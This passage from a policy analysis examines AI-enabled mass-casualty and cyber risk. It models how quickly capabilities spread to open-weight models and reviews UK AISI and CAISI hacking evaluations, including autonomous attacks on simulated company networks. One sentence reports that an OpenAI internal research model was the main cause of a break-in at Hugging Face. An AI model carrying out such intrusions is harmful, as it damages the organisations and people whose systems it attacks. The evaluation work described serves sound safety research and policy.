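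These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that willingness and ability are unrelated. The table shows what happens if willing people are instead a tenth as likely as average to have the ability, as Amodei might suppose, or ten times as likely. It also separates the case where AI multiplies everyone's chances of having the ability by the same factor from the case where it erases the difference in ability between willing people and everyone else.

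| Willing people's chance of being able, before AI | Expected able attackers before AI | After AI, if the difference persists | After AI, if the difference disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as average | 0.008 | 8 | 8 |
| One-tenth of average | 0.0008 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Ten times average | 0.08 | 80 | 8 |

Amodei's claim corresponds to the last figure in the middle row, a rise from 0.0008 to 8. A negative correlation between willingness and skill lowers the expected number before AI, so if AI removes the correlation, the number rises ten-thousandfold instead of a thousandfold. But if the traits that kept willing people from acquiring skill, such as impatience or instability, also keep them from using AI well, the correlation persists and the expected number stays below one.

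The other assumption is that AI improves a person's ability as a whole. An attack actually takes several steps. Suppose there are five, and a willing person has a 1 in 10 chance of managing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of managing all five is

(1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000

which is the starting figure used above. Perfect help with two of the steps would raise the expected number of able attackers only to 0.8, and perfect help with three would raise it to 8. If the AI were good but imperfect, lifting the chance on those three steps to one-half, the answer would be 1.

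Some steps may be much harder than others. If obtaining a controlled material has a 1 in 10,000 chance and everything else together has a 1 in 10 chance, even perfect help with everything else raises the expected number only to 0.08. Nuclear weapons probably resemble this case. In other cases, multiplying the probabilities understates the risk, because the steps are seldom independent and a patient group can retry. A group with a 1 in 10 chance of completing a step on each attempt has about a 65% chance of completing it within ten attempts, provided that a failure does not expose the group or use up its money.

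The thousandfold increase is also far larger than anything Amodei reports. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Tripling would raise 0.008 to 0.024. Models have improved a great deal since then, but to raise the likelihood from negligible to likely, AI would have to remove most of the barriers rather than modestly improve the advice available.

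History provides only a loose check on the starting figure of 0.008. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, at least one person has been both willing and able to kill a few people with a biological agent. The figure therefore makes sense only for a much more destructive attack, and no non-state actor has carried one out, so there is no record from which to estimate it.

### Do enough people want mass death?

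Groups that depend on popular support have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that this holds even for Islamic State, which would not want a biological attack to infect its supporters. They add that the effects of a large biological attack are hard to predict.

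They make an exception for cults and for people who want destruction for its own sake, who have no supporters to lose. The FBI has recently publicised a category of such people it calls nihilistic violent extremists, who act mainly out of hatred of society and want it to collapse. The premise still holds in this narrower form, because the calculation requires only a few hundred willing people, whether or not they belong to organised groups.

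The narrower premise is open to a different objection, which Amodei considers the best one to his argument and has rarely seen raised. The unskilled, disturbed individuals who would gain most from AI may not use it for a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and would take months of patience. Fashion also seems to affect how people kill. Amodei notes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common from the 1990s, with no change in technology to explain the shift.

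Amodei replies that motives change unpredictably, that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers can be very patient, and that the wrong combination has to occur only once. Still, he would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible. His reply is a good reason not to rely on attackers' lack of interest, but it does not show that 800 people would persist through months of difficult work. Persistence is another step in the calculation, and it is unclear whether AI would make it easier.

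### Is information what they lack?

Critics of the idea that AI can supply the missing ability, such as Kempkey and colleagues, often argue that groups also need materials and organisation. Byman and Subrahmanian agree, and add that untrained attackers often fail because of stress or bad logistics. They expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but do not expect a wave of sophisticated attacks.

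Amodei answers that search engines never supplied the practical know-how, whereas a model that helps with troubleshooting can supply some of it. He also thinks materials have become easier to get, citing an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled a request containing the genetic sequence of a past pandemic virus. A DNA sequence is still a long way from a weapon, but the result suggests that controls on materials are weaker than the objection assumes.

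The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the work a person can do with good advice but no hands-on experience. The objection that advice is not enough is close to decisive for nuclear weapons. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, because the work consists almost entirely of information and software, and an AI agent can do some of it directly.

### Will they get access, and can defences keep up?

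The premise that malign groups will have access to advanced AI looks the easiest to defend. In War on the Rocks, a co-founder of an AI safety company, who discloses a commercial interest, argues that violent groups will be drawn to open-weight models, which are free and can run on ordinary equipment. Byman and Subrahmanian counted nearly 369,000 text-generating models hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026.

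But the number of models is a poor guide to what any of them can do, and malign groups may have to wait for one that is capable enough. The longer they wait, the more time defenders have. Amodei doubts that defenders will catch up in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment have to be organised. He is more hopeful about computer security.

### Does only the additional risk count?

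A further objection is that only marginal risk matters. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make this case for open models and set out six steps for assessing what they add:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
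4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They noted that an incomplete analysis may still be right, but does not by itself show an increased risk. They found that open models could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the same information was already online. They also cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the relevant information compared with the internet.

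Using this test, they found well-documented additional harm from fake sexual images of real people, because open models made these much easier to produce and users could remove the safeguards. They judged the additional risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions need rechecking for the models of late 2026.

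Amodei replies that this kind of scepticism underrates how fast the technology is improving. He says that by the end of 2023 models were already giving information that Google could not for some steps of the process. This is compatible with the two studies, since a model might help with a few difficult steps without noticeably improving people's overall results. But he gives no details that would let an outsider check the claim, and a company's account of its own tests is weaker evidence than a published trial.

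Kapoor and colleagues are right to ask about marginal risk, the risk that AI adds, but some decisions depend on the total risk. Suppose that in the earlier calculation ordinary tools had already raised the share able to attack to 1 in 1,000, giving 0.8 expected attackers, and AI then raised it to 1 in 100, giving 8. Keeping AI from attackers could prevent at most the 7.2 that AI added, but a health service or police force would have to prepare for all 8.

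## How long does a new AI capability stay with a few developers?

A few companies train the most capable AI models, so a dangerous new capability will probably exist for a while before malign groups can use it. The time to proliferation runs from when a capability first exists anywhere to when a given kind of group can use it. Defenders often have less time than that, because they may not hear about the capability right away.

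### Three delays

A rough estimate adds three delays together:

time to proliferation = lag until weights are public + time to make the model usable for the task + time to obtain what AI does not supply

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The group then has to find hardware that can run the open-weight model and learn to apply it to the task. Depending on the attack, it may also need materials, premises, accomplices or practice. Subtracting the time that defenders need gives the margin of safety:

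margin of safety = time to proliferation − time defenders need

Suppose, using invented figures, that open-weight models match a dangerous closed model after 6 months, a group takes 3 months to get the model working, and finding equipment and practising takes another 12. The time to proliferation is then 21 months. If defenders need 24 months, the margin is −3 months and the group is ready first. An extortion gang that needs almost nothing except the model might take only 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 months. The same lag between closed and open models can therefore be long enough for defenders to prepare for one kind of attack but too short for another.

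The sum assumes that the group does one thing after another. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of decisions to release AI, that tasks done in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. A group that looked for equipment from the start would be ready after 12 months instead of 21. Aum Shinrikyo already had laboratories and trained chemists, so a similar cult might have little to wait for except the model.

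### Leaders stay ahead, but old capabilities still spread

Even if nobody published or stole a model, a capability would not stay scarce for ever. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why. Their subject is compute, the computing power that goes into training a model. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the same money buys a better model each year. They write a model's performance p as a function of the investment i:

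p = f(i)

where f rises over time. This has two consequences. The investment needed for a fixed level of performance falls, which they call the access effect, and the performance that a fixed investment buys rises, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues follow a hypothetical capability X through three kinds of developer: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first nobody can afford to train a model with X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has a far better model, but X is available to everyone.

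Leading developers can widen their lead because they keep spending more. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The extra spending brings new capabilities sooner, but it does not make existing ones more expensive for others.

The lead is still useful if the leaders' better models can protect people from weaker ones, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues doubt this would work in every field. A very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a slightly weaker one. The lead also shrinks when a capability approaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so leaders have almost no room to improve and followers can catch up completely.

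### How fast does the cost of an old capability fall?

If the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls r-fold a year, a model that first cost C to train costs C/rᵗ after t years. It comes within a budget B after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

years. Take C = $100 million, about the reported cost of GPT-4, B = $1 million and r = 6. Then

t = ln(100) / ln(6) ≈ 4.61 / 1.79 ≈ 2.6 years

and a budget ten times smaller adds another 1.3 years. If another developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model, the wait may be only months.

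The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. To estimate how much extra compute raises capability, it used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same recipe at several sizes. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models also improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what extra compute explained. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But results differed so much between the three Llama families that the plausible range is 1 to 50. At r = 1 the cost never falls, and at r = 50 it falls from $100 million to $1 million in 14 months.

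Others have measured related rates. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the efficiency of image recognition doubled about every 16 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) inferred a threefold yearly gain from the falling price of using open models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, where three of Ho's team work, gives a best guess of tenfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it averages the data, and forecasts about 20-fold over the following year.

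| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 8.9 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of using open language models | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier language models, leaving out distilled ones | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.6 years (never to 1.2) |
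| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2.0 years (6.6 to 1.2) |
| MIRI | Expected rate for developers catching up | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 1.5 years (6.6 to 0.9) |

MIRI's estimate measures how quickly others can reproduce something a leader has already done, which is the quantity that matters most here. Unlike leaders, followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on a stronger model's output. But the estimate rests on little data, and the fitted rates in the full post range from about twofold a year at one level of capability to 30,000-fold at another. Commenters also objected that newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models do more of their computing when people use them, which a count of training compute leaves out. One critic who thought the estimate too high still agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for developers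 who are catching up.

All these rates are measured in computing operations, but the formula uses dollars. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that AI chips' computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, which would raise r from 6 to about 8.5 and shorten the wait to 2.2 years. Their historical example implies a longer wait. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost. Even with cheaper hardware included, that is a fall of only about 3.2-fold a year, which would make the wait four years.

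Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. If other improvements also work best at large scale, developers with small budgets would wait longer than the formula predicts.

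Few terrorist groups would train such a model even if they could afford the compute, because training also takes skilled engineers. The formula is more useful for estimating when many more companies and research groups could train one, because if any of those developers published its model, terrorist groups could use it.

### Four ways a capability can spread

Independent replication is the slowest way for a capability to spread, and the one the cost formula describes best. Leading developers have made it harder by publishing less. OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Other developers still get ideas when employees change jobs or when their own teams make the same discovery.

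However, training a frontier model may take less compute than outsiders think. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). GPT-4, released three years earlier, was the first model to exceed 10²⁵ operations.

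When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. The delay between announcement and publication can be very short. In Commey's comparison of five releases, OpenAI took 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish the largest version, whereas Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss could be downloaded on the day they were announced. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, 11 days after announcing it. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on one independent set of tests, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

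Developers short of computing power have more reason to publish their models' weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because its machines could not keep up with demand. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own hardware, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone.

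A model that anyone can download may still be impractical for most people to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, while the larger version of gpt-oss needs only one. Hardware requirements therefore lengthen the second delay in the sum, and do so much more for a lone attacker than for a wealthy gang.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save a follower most of the original cost. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took 3% as much compute to train. In the cost formula with r = 6, a saving of that size shortens the follower's delay by about two years. However, DistilBERT's makers had full access to the larger model, which someone copying a closed model lacks. A follower also cannot start distilling until it has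 access to the stronger model, whose developer can watch for suspicious use and close accounts.

Theft of a model's weights could eliminate the lag, and even unreleased models are vulnerable to it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. But a state that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it to itself, so its theft would not necessarily help a terrorist group.

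A capability can spread by any one of these routes. Commey's model gives each route a constant rate of success, and the rates add up if the routes are independent. Suppose the yearly rates are 0.3 for replication, 1.0 for publication, 0.5 for distillation and 0.1 for theft. The total is 1.9, so the average wait is 1/1.9 years, or about 6.3 months. Preventing all theft would add less than two weeks, while ending publication would lengthen the wait to about 13 months. These rates are invented, and real routes are not independent, because a company can distil a closed model and then publish the result. But the example shows that blocking one route achieves little while a faster one stays open.

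### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies that target the most advanced models from policies that target a fixed capability. She argues that governments can realistically keep track of the few computing clusters that train the most advanced models, but that keeping a fixed capability away from everyone gets harder each year because its cost falls and more people can afford it.

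Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, the physical bottleneck has remained. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation has still required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

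Toner instead proposes using the delay to prepare. An adaptation buffer is the limited period in which people know what malign groups will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for adapting to new capabilities as well as restricting them, and Pilz and colleagues had called the interval before a dangerous capability reaches malicious actors a "critical period". Toner makes clearer that the buffer depends on what people know. If a capability takes 21 months to spread but defenders learn of it only after 9, they have 12 months to prepare.

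Developers can therefore lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models closed, which delays the spread of a capability. Toner supports this as a temporary measure. Better forecasts and tests can also lengthen the buffer by warning defenders sooner, perhaps before any model has the capability. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices make known pathogens, because the developers' own tests showed the capability approaching.

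This plan is better than indefinite restriction only if defenders can finish in time. Toner accepts that they may not, because progress is too fast or the necessary changes are too difficult. A short delay helps more against a software flaw that engineers can patch in a month than against a disease whose vaccine takes years to develop.

### Whom does withholding a model delay?

A developer that withholds a model also withholds it from defenders, and its rivals may not withhold theirs. Commey models this problem with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can look for substitutes. They might steal a model, distil one, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers and many defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, have few such options.

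If an actor obtains a substitute at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance that it still has none after t years is

e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, the rate λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years for a substitute. After one year, 39% of the sophisticated adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still lack one. If opportunistic attackers have a rate close to zero, nearly all of them would still lack one too. Withholding a model would therefore delay lone attackers most and wealthy criminals least, with many defenders in between. If a rival publishes an equivalent model that all three groups can run, withholding delays none of them.

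Commey then compares four policies by adding up the benefits and harms of each over time:

- keeping the model closed;
- giving it to selected defenders first and publishing it later;
- publishing the weights at once with safeguards;
- publishing them at once with hardly any.

With the baseline figures, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, and keeping the AI model closed is third. Safeguards help in this analysis because they deter some casual misuse, even though experts can remove them.

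A head start helps only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do so at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that they finish first is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With μ = 2.5 and the other baseline figures, this is about 72%. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would barely do better. The number of months on the calendar matters less than how quickly defenders work compared with the people they fear.

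The ranking of the policies depends heavily on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards was best in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3% and publication with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities. Keeping the model closed was best in 32.3% of cases when Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, but in only 7.7% with a narrower range. It also did much better when opportunistic misuse was severe.

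For mass-casualty terrorism, the case for closure depends mainly on the opportunistic attackers. Someone who thinks a few lone attackers could cause a catastrophe should regard arming them as extremely harmful, and could therefore favour closure even though it also holds back defenders. Someone worried mainly about states and rich gangs should expect less benefit from closure. The model cannot settle this because nobody has measured how long sophisticated groups take to find a substitute, how much harm newly equipped opportunists would do, or how quickly most defenders turn access into protection. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking tests, but that measures the lag between models, not how long any group takes to use one.

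### What would make the estimate wrong

The lag is measured from when a capability first exists, a date outsiders may not know. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model was markedly more capable than the company's best public one. If leaders stopped releasing their best models, followers could not distil them through a public service and would have less evidence of what was possible, so the lag would probably grow. But outside defenders would also learn about new dangers later, so they might not have more time to prepare.

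A model can also cause harm before anyone outside its developer can use it. OpenAI investigated a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and found that the main cause was a research model available only inside OpenAI. An article in Lawfare argues that rules on releasing models miss the dangers of using them within companies.

The leading developers might also agree to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits on capability and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's data in reply. Such a pause would postpone new dangers, but if developers of open models did not join, they would catch up, and the lag for the next capability would be shorter.

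The release of open-weight models might stop instead. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, and Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing certainly could prevent their release but has not yet seen enough risk to do so. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping endorsed openness but also called for security and control. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a change in the rules might be imminent. Without new open releases, the wait for a future capability could lengthen from months towards the years estimated by the cost formula, although models already on private computers would remain there.

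Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make older models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The lag for that capability would then be zero, and defenders would have no time to prepare unless they had anticipated the technique.

The largest developers may not always be the first to develop a new capability. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear in expensive general-purpose models, but make an exception for specialised biological tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. A university laboratory could afford to train such a tool, and might publish it before anyone had tested whether it was dangerous.

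## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were two to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on what evaluators tested and how they measured the lag. This lag is the first of the three delays that make up the time to proliferation, and the data on it are much better than the data on the other two.

### Months and points

Evaluators state the distance between open and closed models either as a length of time or as points on a test. Let C(t) be the best score that any closed model has reached by date t, and O(t) the best score of any open-weight model. Then

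score gap = C(t) − O(t)

lag = t − (the date when a closed model first scored at least O(t))

Both the score gap and the lag in months are needed because closed models improve in jumps, and a jump can produce a large score gap while the lag stays short. If closed models gained a steady v points a month, the score gap would always equal v times the lag, and one number would be enough.

This happened with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2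 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2, and AISI counts it among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Because the jump came after Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 matches, it widened the gap in scores without lengthening the lag in time. The two institutes used different tests, but that does not explain the contrast, since CAISI's combined measure of hacking ability also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6.

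The lag is the better guide to when an existing capability will be free to download, and the score gap to how well equipped a defender with a closed model is against an attacker with an open one. A jump at the frontier can also lengthen the lag later, because the lag grows by a day every day until an open-weight model matches it.

### General ability

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The two estimates differ at least partly because of how Epoch AI measured the lag, so the drop does not by itself show that open models caught up quickly. The three-month figure is an average over January 2023 to October 2025, and a one-year lag throughout 2024 would alone have pushed that average above four months.

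In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the first five months of the year and found an average lag of four months. For each day, its researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as matching an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

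That rule is generous to open models. When the researchers instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The choice of rule matters for models like Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). But its uncertainty range, 148 to 159, is too wide to tell exactly which closed model it matched.

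The score gap in the May study averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. In October 2025 the gap was about 7 points, but the two figures are on different scales. Epoch AI described the earlier gap as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and by May those two models were less than 3 points apart on its updated index. The rise in the lag from three months to four is also weak evidence of a trend, because one figure is an average over nearly three years and the other over only five months.

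*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a simpler method. For each major open release, Raschka counts the days between the weights becoming public and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first scored as well on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026.

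On November 4, 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By December 3, no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The top closed score had meanwhile risen to 368. The lag grows each day until a better open-weight model is released, so a figure quoted on release day is the lowest for that period. Epoch AI's daily averages avoid this problem because they include the days between releases.

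The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out on December 1. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and nobody replaced them, the gap would return to nearly half a year. Raschka treats each score as exact, so the day counts look more precise than they are.

Few lone attackers have the hardware to run these leading models, so the lag for smaller models is more relevant to them. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year (listed in *Open-weight models*).

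### The British hacking tests

AISI uses two kinds of hacking test. One kind consists of narrow tasks that each call for a specific skill, and AISI compared models on 70 of them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security training, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience in security, 19 call for three to ten years, and 8 call for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

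At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. Another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran all 96 tasks with a limit 20 times higher, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Each model made ten runs, each of up to 100 million tokens.

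GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months is for the best open-weight model on each kind of test, and the second-best was further behind on the range.

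In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months, so the lag seems to have shortened. The narrow tasks are better evidence of this than the range, because AISI has many tasks and few ranges. Each estimate is still based on only a handful of models. In July, AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

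Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 compared with $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 compared with $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A low price partly makes up for unreliability, because an attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but retrying doesn't help if the model always stalls at the same step.

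### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI combines many tests into one scale with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that have not all taken the same tests. It rescales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task.

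CAISI fitted separate scales for general ability and hacking, using 15 benchmarks and 35 models for the general scale. GLM-5.2's general ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, both in general and in hacking.

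### Kimi K3 and the closed frontier

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models, which the institutes did not name. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They gained control of the target, the most serious kind of attack, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

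On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. They tested Kimi K3 on a limited set of tasks because of how Moonshot was hosting it, and they placed it on CAISI's hacking scale using ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint study, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier, where the standard error was 0.9 points. Differences in test setup can probably change a score by more than the reported error.

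### The lag in hacking at the end of 2026

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a version of its index that measures hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report the scores behind this estimate and warn that some come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). By October the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171.

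Open-weight models then repeated the spring jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compared Moonshot's latest model with one that represented the closed frontier in June. AISI tested both on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones and found them about equal. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after June, so AISI concluded that its July estimate of the lag had broadly held.

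*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 to run. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) says AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards, so refusals do not explain why it did no better.

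Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%. The result is strong evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro can do something no open-weight model had done before, but only weak evidence that it matches Mythos 5. None of the simulated networks had human defenders.

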